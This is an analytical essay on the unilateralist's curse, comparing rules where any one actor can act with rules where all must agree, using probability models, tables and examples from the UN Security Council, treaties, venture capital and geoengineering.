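Informed people can disagree widely about the danger of artificial intelligence. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about it. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these were the chances that one particular AI project would end in catastrophe, and that success would be worth 1 and catastrophe −L. Then μ would be the chance of success minus L times the chance of catastrophe. For the concerned group μ is negative whenever L is more than 4, and for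 the sceptics only when L is more than about 830. For any L in between, the two groups disagree about whether the average such project is good or bad, even if they agree on the values of success and catastrophe.

Experts also have no shared view that could settle the matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, though it notes that such surveys are very uncertain. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI, finds that the two sides disagree even though both want AI to benefit humanity, and traces their dispute about existential risk mainly to different beliefs about what causes what.

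A dispute about μ matters more when there are more actors. With σ = τ = 1, one naive actor does net harm only if μ is below about −0.87, but five do net harm whenever μ is below about −0.36. Two people who put μ at −0.2 and −0.6 can agree that a single scientist should be free to publish but disagree about whether five should be.

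## The veto as an exact mirror image, and where the symmetry fails

A group that fears its most optimistic member could switch to a rule that everyone must agree. Bostrom and colleagues state in one sentence, without proof, that the two rules are formally equivalent. The claim is exactly true in the model, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The proof

A veto over publication is an any-one rule for secrecy when we treat secrecy as the action. If publishing a finding is worth V compared with keeping it secret, then secrecy is worth −V compared with publishing. A scientist who estimates V at −0.2 thinks secrecy is worth +0.2, and under the all-must-agree rule can impose it alone.

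To get from here to the losses, reverse the sign of every true value and every error. The true values now have a mean of −μ instead of μ, with the same spread. The errors follow the same distribution as before, because a bell curve centred on zero is its own mirror image. Every estimate changes sign too, so "at least one estimate is above zero", the condition for acting under the any-one rule, becomes "at least one estimate is below zero", the condition for a veto. Each wrong action turns into a missed action of the same size, and each missed action into a wrong one. So for the same N, σ and τ,

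loss under the any-one rule at μ = loss under the all-must-agree rule at −μ

where the loss is the perfect-knowledge payoff minus what the group actually gets. For five naive actors with σ = τ = 1, the numbers are:

| μ | Perfect-knowledge payoff | Any-one payoff | Any-one loss | All-must-agree payoff | All-must-agree loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.198 | −0.065 | 0.263 | 0.088 | 0.110 |
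| 0 | 0.399 | 0.211 | 0.188 | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| +0.5 | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.110 | 0.435 | 0.263 |

The two loss columns contain the same values in reverse order. The payoffs don't match in this way because they are relative to not acting, and that baseline changes when secrecy is the action. The all-must-agree payoff at μ equals μ plus the any-one payoff at −μ, so at μ = +0.5 it is 0.5 − 0.065 = 0.435.

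The proof holds even if the errors aren't independent, as long as any pattern of errors across the group is as likely as its reverse. Estimates must therefore be too high as often as they are too low. If a group's estimates all run high, its mirror image is a group whose estimates run equally low.

The results for a fixed true value also carry over to vetoes. With σ = 1, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of five veto-holders blocks an action worth +1, and the expected loss is greatest for an action of about that value. Vetoes therefore do the most harm when a proposal is clearly worthwhile but an honest judge could still think otherwise.

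### Worse than approving everything

The any-one rule does net harm when the group would do better never to act. The veto, its mirror image, does net harm when the group would do better to approve everything unread, which has a payoff of μ. At μ = +0.5, five veto-holders get 0.435 per finding, while a journal that printed everything it received would get 0.5, so the scientists' careful reading lowers their payoff by 0.065 per finding.

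The break-even points are the earlier ones with the sign changed, so five veto-holders do worse than approving everything whenever μ is above about 0.36. As the number of veto-holders grows, the group approves almost nothing and its payoff approaches zero, however good the proposals are.

The two failures look very different to the groups' members. At μ = −0.5, the any-one group ends up worse off than when it started. At μ = +0.5, the group with vetoes still gains from nearly everything it approves, so its members would have to examine what they rejected to learn that they had done badly.

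### Renaming a rule and changing it

If any one of five scientists can publish a finding, keeping it secret requires all five. These are two descriptions of the same fact, so when V is −1, the harm is the same whether we call it a wrong publication or a missed chance to keep a secret. Likewise, "pausing AI development needs every developer" and "continuing needs only one" describe the same rule.

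Requiring five signatures before publication, instead of one, changes the rule itself and not just its name. The chance that a finding worth −1 is published falls from 58 percent to about one in ten thousand, and the chance that a finding worth +1 stays hidden rises from about one in ten thousand to 58 percent. Renaming a rule can't change any outcome while everyone's opinion stays the same, so a changed outcome shows that the rule is different.

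The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them haven't, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), although 179 states are parties. The deadlock is the same whether we say that the ban needs all 44 or that any one of them can block it, but the treaty would be in force today if it had required ratification by any 44 states. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for agreements between states, a treaty takes effect in whatever way its text provides, and needs the consent of every negotiating state only if the text doesn't specify how.

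It still wouldn't bind the nine, since the same convention says that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Changing who can block an action sometimes changes the action too. Here, a ban on everyone becomes a ban among willing countries, and its V may be much lower.

Changing what happens by default can also change the decision rule. The European Union froze the assets of Russia's central bank in 2022. All 27 governments then had to agree every six months to prolong the freeze, so any one of them could end it by refusing, according to the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS, 2025). In December 2025 the EU adopted a new regulation by qualified majority, against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia. The six-monthly renewals are no longer necessary, according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025). Even if the two governments' opinions have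 not changed, neither can now unfreeze the money alone.

The same voters can produce very different results under different rules. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), AI systems voted on offers in a bargaining game. Where their interests conflicted, majority rule led to a change in 15 of 24 cases. Unanimity did so in only 2, and both of those changes benefited everyone. The experiment is also a reason for caution about names and labels, because presentation can change how voters vote, even though it doesn't change the result of a given set of votes. Of 60 games under unanimity, 26 passed a mutually beneficial offer when the display included counts but not when it showed only a reminder of the threshold, and one passed such an offer only with the reminder.

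### The Security Council veto

Any member of the League of Nations Council could block action, which led to gridlock, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). The founders of the United Nations, the League's successor, gave a veto only to the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). If a resolution is worth +1 in the model with σ = 1, fifteen naive veto-holders would block it 93 percent of the time and five would block it 58 percent of the time, leaving aside the other votes a resolution needs.

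Those figures are based on the assumption that vetoes come from honest errors. Bostrom and colleagues grant that some vetoes reflect national interests but think others may reflect different views of the common good. For example, the United States said it vetoed a 2011 resolution condemning Israeli settlements because the resolution would impede peace talks.

The voting record allows a rough test. If the five permanent members wanted the same thing and made independent errors of the same size, each would cast about a fifth of the vetoes. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) attributes 156 of 320 to the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 to the United States and only 18 to France. Neither France nor the United Kingdom has cast one since 1990. Vetoes also cluster by subject. Since 2011, 18 draft resolutions on Syria have been vetoed, and Russia cast a veto on every one. Among the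 Norwegian grant reviewers, stable personal tendencies accounted for about 3 percent of disagreement. They clearly matter far more on the Security Council, whether they come from interests or settled convictions.

The record does fit the model in one respect, since a single dissenter usually decides. The 320 vetoes blocked 265 proposals, so at least three-quarters of them must have failed because of one member alone.

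Some vetoes clearly did not come from a low estimate of the proposal's value. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1955, the Soviet Union vetoed 15 applicants for membership on 13 December, including Ireland, Austria and Italy, on the same day that China vetoed Mongolia, which the Soviet Union supported. The next day the Soviet delegate withdrew the vetoes and proposed a list of 16 countries that left out Mongolia and Japan, and all 16 joined. It is very unlikely that the Soviet estimate of what Irish membership was worth to the world had risen overnight. The United States, by contrast, opposed five of the applicants but abstained, on the grounds that there could be "honest differences of opinion".

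Vetoes for private gain need a different remedy from mistaken ones. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), each party gets a benefit b if a proposal passes and a private payoff s if it uses its veto, and it expects each of the others to refrain with probability q. Letting the proposal through is then the better choice only if

b × q^(N−1) ≥ s

If s is a tenth of b, each of 5 parties has to be at least 56 percent confident that each of the others won't veto before it is worth withholding its own veto. With 29 parties, the threshold rises to 92 percent. A party that expects somebody else to veto anyway may as well veto too and collect the private payoff. Better information about V would reduce honest errors, but it would not remove this incentive.

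### Second chances

Even when all the actors want what is best, the symmetry depends on treating every decision as final. People can usually propose a vetoed action again, but nobody could undo a landowner's release of rabbits in Australia.

Suppose that five actors reconsider an action every year, that they make fresh, independent errors each time, and that the action is permanent once it happens. With σ = 1, the two rules then drift apart:

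| Rounds | Any-one rule: chance that an action worth −1 has happened | All-must-agree rule: chance that an action worth +1 is still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

When a group decides again each year, members with vetoes can later approve an action they wrongly blocked. If any member can act alone, each year is another chance for someone to act by mistake, so two rounds with five actors are as dangerous as one round with ten. This is a strong argument for requiring everyone to agree when actions are permanent and refusals aren't.

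The argument weakens if the veto-holders don't reconsider. If each makes the same error every year, the chance of a block stays at 58 percent. Brown (1955), in *Survey of Membership Problem, 1955*, a US State Department paper written nine months before the membership deal, counted 14 applicants that had majority support but faced a Soviet veto. Brown thought that unless positions changed, the Council might confirm the deadlock without voting again. A different proposal ended the deadlock. The Council also used a revised text to renew aid deliveries into Syria in July 2022, days after a Russian veto. A second proposal often succeeds because its supporters have given something up, so the group may get less than the original V.

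Repeatedly proposing an action can also weaken the protection that vetoes give. An action worth −0.25 has a 1 percent chance of getting past five veto-holders in a single round, but a 41 percent chance of doing so at least once in fifty rounds. For an action worth −1, the chance over fifty rounds is still below 1 percent.

A veto is sometimes permanent too. If a play opens tomorrow and someone vetoes today's rehearsal, the cast can't make it up next week. And if other people can quickly undo an action, a mistaken action may last no longer than a mistaken veto, although Bostrom and colleagues warn that opponents can waste resources by repeatedly undoing each other's work.

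### The cost of waiting

Even if the group later reverses a veto, it loses whatever the action would have achieved in the meantime. In the example of the action worth +1, the group could vote again each year, with new errors in the actors' estimates. If the action's value doesn't fade, the group can keep proposing it and eventually gets the full benefit. If a tenth of the remaining value disappears with each failed vote, the group gets 0.88 on average. If half disappears, it gets 0.59, which isn't much better than the 0.42 from a single vote.

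Even a short delay can do irreparable harm. Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025) reports that before the vote of 18 September 2025, the United States had vetoed four other resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. According to the Gaza health authorities, more than 65,000 people had been killed since the war began. We can't know whether any of those resolutions would have stopped the fighting, but if one would have, adopting it later couldn't bring back the people who died in the meantime.

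Delay therefore favours the any-one rule when benefits would be lost by waiting, and vetoes when people use the time to learn. If further study halves σ from 1 to 0.5, the chance that at least one of five veto-holders blocks an action worth +1 falls from 58 to 11 percent. Under the any-one rule, someone may act before the study is finished.

### What people see, and what they take for granted

Skewed values also break the symmetry, because the mirror image of a world with rare catastrophes is a world with rare great benefits. Vetoes work better in the first world and the any-one rule works better in the second, unless the actors can recognise the extreme cases in advance.

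Missed benefits are usually harder to see than harms like Australia's rabbits, because no one can point to the good that a blocked proposal would have done. On the Security Council, even the proposals can be invisible. Security Council Report describes the "pocket veto", where members drop or weaken a draft because they expect a permanent member to block it. Written records exist only for drafts that somebody circulates, so the official count of vetoes leaves out an unknown number of cases. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after almost every veto, but a pocket veto doesn't trigger one.

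This doesn't change the size of either loss, but it affects which rule people choose and how well they judge. A group that learns mostly from visible disasters will grant too many vetoes, so correcting for the losses it can't see favours the any-one rule. A scientist who publishes a harmful finding may learn from the result, while one who wrongly vetoes a useful finding never sees evidence of the mistake. Sometimes, though, the harm from acting is the harder loss to see, because it can be slow and diffuse. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures when people look back at those who acted alone.

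Doing nothing may be dangerous, but in principle this does not break the symmetry, because V compares acting with not acting and so already includes that danger. The symmetry breaks when the actors treat the status quo as safe, and this error favours the any-one rule. If all five actors overlook a danger worth half a σ, their estimates are too low by 0.5. Five veto-holders then block an action worth +1 84 percent of the time instead of 58 percent, while a group under the any-one rule still misses it only 0.3 percent of the time. The same bias lowers the chance that somebody under the any-one rule takes an action worth −1 from 58 to 29 percent.

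Exaggerating the danger of waiting makes a veto more valuable. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might make an immensely powerful explosive. He kept quiet at first, then told colleagues because Germany was probably working on a bomb. As Bostrom and colleagues tell it, this set off the British bomb project, and Rotblat later decided that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. If all five actors overestimate the danger of waiting by half a σ, the chance that one of them takes an action worth −1 rises to 84 percent.

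People who find inaction intolerable may also bypass a veto. In 1999, NATO expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto a Security Council resolution authorising intervention in Kosovo, so it intervened without one. A permanent member could block the Council's approval, but not the intervention itself.

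## Which rule does less harm, given the odds and the stakes

The any-one rule and the all-must-agree rule give different results only when the actors disagree about an action. So a group choosing between them needs to know whether the actions that divide its members are, on average, worth taking.

### Counting the split verdicts

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the answer for two judges in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984; journal version 1986), three decades before Bostrom and colleagues' paper. They compare two kinds of economy in which everyone makes mistakes. In a *polyarchy*, their model of a market, two firms judge projects independently, and a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other. In a *hierarchy*, their model of a bureaucracy, a lower office passes the projects it likes to a higher office, which makes the final decision. A project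 needs one approval in a polyarchy and two in a hierarchy, so with two actors these are the any-one rule and the all-must-agree rule. Sah and Stiglitz compare them to electrical components in parallel and in series.

Suppose a share α of projects are good and gain x₁ each, while the rest are bad and lose x₂ each. Each of two judges approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a smaller probability p₂. If each judge approves a project with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) under the any-one rule and p² under the all-must-agree rule. The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the judges disagree.

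Switching from the all-must-agree rule to the any-one rule therefore adds 2p₁(1 − p₁) of the good projects and 2p₂(1 − p₂) of the bad ones. The switch pays if the extra gains exceed the extra losses. After dividing both sides by two, the any-one rule does better when

α × p₁(1 − p₁) × x₁ > (1 − α) × p₂(1 − p₂) × x₂

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) explains this by supposing that both people review every project, then asking whether a project with one yes and one no is worth doing. If it is, one approval should be enough; otherwise, both should be required.

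### Stakes of twenty to one

The condition becomes simpler when people judge good and bad projects equally well, so that p₂ = 1 − p₁. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time about both kinds, p(1 − p) is 0.21 on both sides and cancels. The condition is then α × x₁ > (1 − α) × x₂, which means the average project is worth doing.

Which rule does less harm doesn't depend on how accurate the judges are or how many there are. With N judges, the chance of a disagreement is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, which is the same for p and for 1 − p. The bell-curve model has the same symmetry, which is why the better rule for the five naive scientists depended only on whether μ was positive or negative.

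Now suppose that a bad action does twenty times as much harm as a good one does good. Taking every proposed action is then worthwhile only if more than 20 in 21, or about 95 percent, are good. If 90 percent are good and two actors are each right 70 percent of the time, the any-one rule does an average net harm of 0.20 per proposal, counting the benefit of a good action as 1. The all-must-agree rule does an average net good of 0.26.

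This would settle many arguments about dangerous technology in favour of vetoes, but only if people mistake disasters for good ideas as easily as they mistake good ideas for bad ones. The next table keeps p₁ at 70 percent and shows, for different values of p₂, what share of proposals must be good for the any-one rule to do better with two actors.

| Chance that one judge approves a bad action | Loss equals gain | Loss is 20 times the gain | Loss is 100 times the gain |
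|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% | 98% |
| 3% | 12% | 73% | 93% |
| 1% | 5% | 49% | 83% |

If each judge approves only 1 percent of disastrous proposals, the any-one rule can do less harm at stakes of twenty to one, even when slightly more than half of all proposals are disastrous. Both judges reject nearly every disastrous proposal, so the choice of rule seldom matters for those proposals.

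Large harms are often easier to see than small ones, as they are in the bell-curve model. Even with the heavy-tailed errors that fitted Bailey's measurements, five actors choosing among actions worth +1 and −20 would do better under the any-one rule as long as more than about 15 percent of the actions were good. The 95 percent figure is right for dangers that are no easier to see when they are larger, perhaps because nobody has thought of how things could go wrong. People who argue for vetoes from the stakes alone assume that the danger is of this kind.

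### Why Sah and Stiglitz favoured the any-one rule

Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible than those favouring hierarchy, even though they also thought that most ideas are unprofitable and that the worst projects can lose far more than the best can make. Those two beliefs would favour hierarchy if good and bad projects were judged equally reliably.

Their conclusion depends partly on the judges being strict, meaning that each approves the average project less than half the time. If good and bad projects are equally common and have equal stakes, the any-one rule does less harm whenever a judge is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The two rules give different results only when the judges disagree, in which case the any-one rule approves the project. Two strict judges who each approve 60 percent of good projects and 20 percent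 of bad ones will disagree on 48 percent of the good and 32 percent of the bad, so the any-one rule is better. Two lenient judges who each approve 90 percent of good projects and 40 percent of bad ones will disagree on 18 percent of the good and 48 percent of the bad, so it is better to require both to approve.

Sah and Stiglitz show that rare large losses also favor the any-one rule when each judge's chance of approving a project rises linearly with its profit. Everyone then rejects the worst projects, and judges disagree mostly about middling ones. If the average profit stays the same, a few terrible projects must be offset by many that are slightly better than average, and the any-one rule approves more of those. But the result covers only a limited range of losses, because the chance of approval soon falls to zero as losses grow. The linear assumption also excludes disasters that look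 like ordinary projects.

Sah and Stiglitz found that the any-one rule has a further advantage when judges choose their own standards. In their example, with equal gains and losses, it earns more if fewer than half of the projects are good, the opposite of the result for fixed, equally reliable judgements. They explain in a revised version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985) that people facing a poor mix of projects become stricter, and strictness makes second chances more valuable. Naive actors don't adjust their standards in this way.

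For decisions about the common good, it is reasonable to assume that people judge strictly in some fields, such as releasing new organisms into the wild, which most people initially oppose. The assumption that the worst actions are also the most obviously bad is harder to accept. A firm that funds product ideas has seen many similar products fail, but nobody has comparable experience of a pandemic that began with a published method.

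### Between one vote and all the votes

A group can also choose a rule between the two extremes by requiring k approvals out of n. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their model to such committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. They combine the odds and the stakes into one number, β = (1 − α)x₂ / (αx₁), which is the expected loss from the bad projects divided by the expected gain from the good ones. If β is 1 and the judges are equally reliable about both kinds of project, a simple majority is best. The higher β is, the more approvals the committee should require.

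If judges are right 70 percent of the time, each yes multiplies the odds that an action is good by 7/3, and each no divides them by 7/3. With equal numbers of good and bad actions, the odds start at 1 to 1. If losses are twenty times the gains (β = 20), the odds have to reach 20 to 1 before acting is worthwhile. Three more approvals than refusals give odds of 12.7 to 1 and four give 29.6 to 1, so approvals have to outnumber refusals by at least four.

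A committee of five can reach that margin only by unanimity, since a four-to-one vote has a margin of three. A committee of nine needs seven approvals, and under that rule it gains 0.19 per proposal. It gains 0.02 if it requires all nine, loses 0.54 with a simple majority, and loses 9.1 if any one member can approve. At these stakes, the veto is far safer than letting any one member approve, but it gives up most of the gain from requiring seven approvals.

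A committee of 101 needs only 53 approvals, barely a majority. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that when judges are equally reliable about good and bad projects, the best rule gets closer to a simple majority as the committee grows. The result depends on the judges making their errors independently. If the 53 supporters had all read the same flawed report, their votes would be much weaker evidence that the project is good.

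### When the actors want different things

Requiring a large majority can also be best when nobody makes mistakes. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) also considers sulfate aerosols, but asks how much to release instead of whether to release any. Each country's preferred amount depends on how climate change affects it. Weitzman cites an estimated cost of around eight billion dollars a year, which a medium-sized economy could pay alone. Other countries couldn't easily reverse the release, so the country that wants the most sets the level for everyone. Weitzman calls this country the free driver, by analogy with the free rider who leaves others to pay for a public good.

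In the model, people lose λ for every unit above the level they prefer and 1 − λ for every unit below it. If λ is more than a half, overshooting is worse than undershooting. Raising the level by one small unit harms each person who already has enough by λ and benefits each person who still wants more by 1 − λ. If F is the share who have enough, further increases are worthwhile until λF equals (1 − λ)(1 − F), which happens when F = 1 − λ. At the best level for the world, a share λ of the population therefore still wants more.

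Voters can find this level under a rule that requires approval from a share λ of them for any increase and a share 1 − λ for any decrease. Weitzman suggests treating overshooting as three times as bad as undershooting, though he calls the number somewhat arbitrary. λ is then 3/4, so any increase needs a three-quarters majority.

Suppose that twenty countries of equal size prefer levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and that λ is 3/4.

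| Who decides | Resulting level | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The country that wants the most | 20 | 7.1 |
| Nobody (no aerosols) | 0 | 2.6 |
| All countries must agree to each increase | 1 | 2.4 |
| Three-quarters must agree to each increase | 5 or 6 | 1.9 |

In this example, the free driver leaves the world worse off than it would be with no aerosols. Weitzman notes that this needn't be so. In the model, letting the free driver decide is better than using no aerosols if the average preferred level is more than λ times the highest one. Here the average is 10.5 and the threshold is 15. If the countries preferred levels from 101 to 120 instead, the free driver would overshoot by just as much, but the world would be better off than with no aerosols.

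Some of this carries over to actors who share a goal and make errors. In both cases, the most extreme actor decides, and a group should require more agreement when wrongly acting does more harm than wrongly holding back. The required majority doesn't carry over. With λ = 3/4, Weitzman's rule needs 76 votes out of 101, while the committee of 101 fallible judges needed only 53 at much higher stakes. Each additional judge adds evidence about a single answer, but each additional country has its own interests, which more information won't reconcile.

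Using Weitzman's vote to correct errors could make a group too cautious. If the twenty countries were all estimating the same ideal level, with independent errors and no other information, they should choose a level 0.15σ below their average estimate. The three-quarters vote would set the level about 0.67σ below that average. Weitzman also admits he has no good answer for why a country able to act alone would agree to be bound by the vote.

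### One partner's support in venture capital

Venture-capital firms, which invest in young companies, are more likely to let one partner decide on early deals than on later ones. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, asked 55 of the largest such firms in the United States how their investment committees vote, and 35 replied. For the earliest deals, called seed deals, 60 percent let one partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30 percent let one partner go ahead unless somebody vetoes the deal. The committees had about ten members on average, so under the first rule a seed deal can go ahead with one partner in favour and nine against. At the next stage, only 20 percent leave the decision to one partner, and the share is lower still for mature companies, where firms rely on majorities or unanimity.

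*Catching outliers*, by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (accepted by the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), reports that the firms say they do this to catch outliers. Data on 8,603 investment rounds in the paper's 2020 draft suggest how much outliers matter. At least three-quarters of seed investments returned nothing, but the top 1 percent returned about 125 times the money invested or more. In the third and later rounds after the seed stage, more than half of investments returned something, and the top 1 percent returned about 20 times the money or more. An investor can't lose more than the amount invested, so one deal that returns 125 times its cost pays for 124 complete failures of the same size.

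Huge gains favour the any-one rule only when most partners fail to see them coming. If every partner could recognise a company that would become hugely successful, they would all vote for it and the rule wouldn't matter. In Malenko and colleagues' model, each partner understands a different aspect of a company, such as its technology, market or managers, and the company's value is the sum of these aspects. When the aspects have heavy-tailed values, an enormous total nearly always comes from one extraordinary aspect, while the rest are mediocre. Only one partner then sees anything special, and a majority would turn the company down. When the aspects follow a bell curve, a very high total usually comes from several good aspects, so more partners see the company's promise.

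Malenko and colleagues prove that the any-one rule is best if enough of the total value comes from these rare successes. In their numerical example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. The chance that at least one returns ten times its cost or more is 56 percent if one partner's support is enough, 20 percent under majority rule and 15 percent under unanimity. They point out that the example exaggerates the difference because it assumes each partner's information is independent of the others'.

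Letting any one partner approve a company works better than vetoes in this model because the partners are extremely strict. The simple test for equally reliable judges gives the opposite answer, since the average company that asks for money isn't worth funding. In the example, only 1 percent of companies get funded even when any of the five partners can approve one. Polyarchy also did better with strict judges in Sah and Stiglitz's model. The partners in Malenko and colleagues' model become stricter when one vote is enough, but naive actors would not.

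The result also holds only if the partners want the same thing. If each cares mainly about the aspect they know best, they back too many pet projects, and a rule that needs more votes does better. The survey covers which rules the firms use, but not whether those rules make them more money.

### Heavy-tailed losses

The same argument supports vetoes when losses are heavy-tailed and gains are capped. Malenko and colleagues reverse their model in an appendix to cover late-stage investments and loans. A lender can earn no more than the agreed interest but can lose the whole loan. In the reversed model, an extremely bad project usually has one terrible aspect and several ordinary ones. A unanimity rule always stops it because the partner who sees the terrible aspect objects, but any weaker rule sometimes lets it through.

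We can infer that this also holds for decisions about the common good, though they don't show it. Suppose that five specialists review an experiment on a flu virus. The virologist expects a useful result, the statistician approves of the design, and two others find nothing wrong. Only the engineer notices that the ventilation could let the virus escape. A majority vote would approve the experiment four to one. If the benefits are modest and the possible harm is enormous, letting the engineer block it is worth some mistaken vetoes.

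The venture firms' example is a poor guide to such cases because only the firms' own losses are capped. A fund that backs a dangerous experiment can lose no more than its stake, but everyone else may lose much more, so the best rule for the fund can be the wrong one for society as a whole.

### When both tails are heavy

Some actions could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. A gene drive might end malaria in a region or do lasting damage to its ecosystems. To model such cases, suppose five naive actors each judge a different aspect of an action. In an extreme action, one aspect is overwhelmingly good or bad, and the other four are each equally likely to look good or bad. The last three columns give the combined payoff from facing one triumph and one disaster, counting the smaller of the two as 1.

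| Rule | Triumphs that go ahead | Disasters that go ahead | Equal size | Triumph 20 times larger | Disaster 20 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 100% | 94% | 0.06 | 19.1 | −17.8 |
| Majority | 69% | 31% | 0.38 | 13.4 | −5.6 |
| All five must agree | 6% | 0% | 0.06 | 1.3 | 0.06 |

The argument for either extreme rule fails if the two tails are equally heavy. The any-one rule approves every triumph, but it also approves nearly every disaster, because one of the other four aspects almost always looks good. The all-must-agree rule rejects every disaster and nearly every triumph. Each captures only 6 percent of the payoff possible with perfect knowledge, compared with 38 percent for majority rule. When the good tail is much heavier, the any-one rule is again the best of the three, and when the bad tail is much heavier, the all-must-agree rule is. If a group can't tell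 which tail is heavier, the stakes give it no reason to prefer either extreme rule.

This result also depends on how readily actors give support or object. If an ordinary aspect wins an actor's support only 10 percent of the time, the any-one rule still approves every triumph but lets through only 34 percent of disasters, which raises its payoff with equal tails from 0.06 to 0.66. The veto rule has the same payoff if an ordinary aspect draws an objection only 10 percent of the time. When disasters are twenty times larger, the stricter any-one rule's payoff falls to −5.9, while the payoff from sparing vetoes stays at 0.66.

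Sparing vetoes work this well only if somebody examines the aspect that matters. In Malenko and colleagues' numerical example, the five partners together understand only 5 of the 20 relevant aspects. If the same were true of a dangerous action, three-quarters of disasters would come from an aspect none of them had examined. Five actors who each object to an ordinary aspect half the time would block most of these disasters by accident, letting through only 3 percent. If they each objected only 10 percent of the time, they would let through 59 percent.

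## Actors who allow for the fact that their choice may decide the outcome

Most of the losses described so far depend on the actors being naive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only irrational actors, although people often describe it as a problem for any well-meaning group. A rational actor would ask why nobody else had acted and would be more careful. The post accepts the mathematics of Bostrom and colleagues, who make the same point but doubt that people can do the necessary reasoning. The post presents that reasoning as more feasible, at least for firms.

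### Two reasons to distrust a favourable estimate

An actor can correct an estimate in two ways. *Shrinking* the estimate means moving it towards the prior mean, because an unusually high estimate probably contains a positive error. In the bell-curve model, the best guess at V for someone whose estimate is x is

μ + (x − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

When σ = τ, the adjusted estimate is halfway between the original estimate and μ. If μ is −0.5, an estimate of 0.3 becomes −0.1, and only estimates above 0.5 justify acting. But if μ is zero, shrinking halves every estimate without changing its sign, so the actor does what a naive one would.

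*Conditioning on being decisive* means asking what the action is worth in the cases where one's own choice matters. Under the any-one rule, those are the cases where everyone else declines. Suppose that μ = 0 and σ = τ = 1. Scientist E estimated the value of the harmful finding at +0.3, which shrinks to +0.15 and still favours publication. But if the other four scientists are naive, E's choice matters only when all four have estimates below zero, and the finding is then worth −0.73 on average. E should therefore not publish, even without hearing what the others think.

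The table shows what each correction achieves for five actors under the any-one rule when σ = τ = 1.

| What the five actors do | μ = −0.5 | μ = 0 | μ = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on any estimate above zero (naive) | −0.065 | 0.211 | 0.588 |
| Shrink only | 0.055 | 0.211 | 0.548 |
| Shrink and condition on being decisive | 0.137 | 0.332 | 0.643 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.198 | 0.399 | 0.698 |

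Shrinking by itself can do harm. When μ is +0.5, each actor reasons that most actions are good and so accepts estimates down to −0.5. That is sensible for someone deciding alone, but five such actors go ahead with 97 percent of all actions and earn less than naive actors.

Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, study "cursed" players, who know how others tend to behave and how good the options tend to be, but respond as if the two were unrelated. In the model used here, a cursed scientist knows that colleagues often decline to publish but infers nothing about the finding from their decision. Such a scientist shrinks the estimate but makes no other adjustment, which gives the payoffs in the second row.

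### A threshold for everyone

E's calculation assumed four naive colleagues, but they might reason the same way E does. If everyone becomes more cautious, people with mildly favourable estimates will also refuse, so a refusal is weaker evidence against the action. The group needs a threshold that makes sense when everyone uses it. With such a threshold, an actor whose estimate equals the threshold, and who supposes that everyone else's estimate is below it, should expect the action to be worth zero.

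Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, for μ = 0 and σ = τ = 1, this threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. The next table adds other group sizes and the payoffs.

| Actors | Best common threshold | Payoff if naive | Payoff with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.282 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.233 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.211 | 0.332 |
| 20 | 1.84 | 0.090 | 0.354 |

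When actors allow for the fact that their choice may decide the outcome, adding more of them helps instead of doing harm. Twenty such actors who never communicate do about as well as five who decide by majority vote.

With five actors, the threshold of 1.13 cuts the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from 58 to 8 percent. But the group also misses an action worth +1 about 5 percent of the time, whereas naive actors would almost never miss it.

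Armstrong's 2012 report shows that such a threshold needs no enforcement. If identical actors who can't communicate all use the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the result by changing strategy alone, so the strategy is a Nash equilibrium.

A veto-holder has to make the opposite correction. Armstrong argued in a 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues that people who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefit. A veto matters only when everyone else is in favour, so a veto-holder should approve some actions that look slightly harmful. When μ = 0 and σ = τ = 1, each of two veto-holders should approve any action they estimate at −0.54 or better, and each of four should approve any they estimate at −1 or better.

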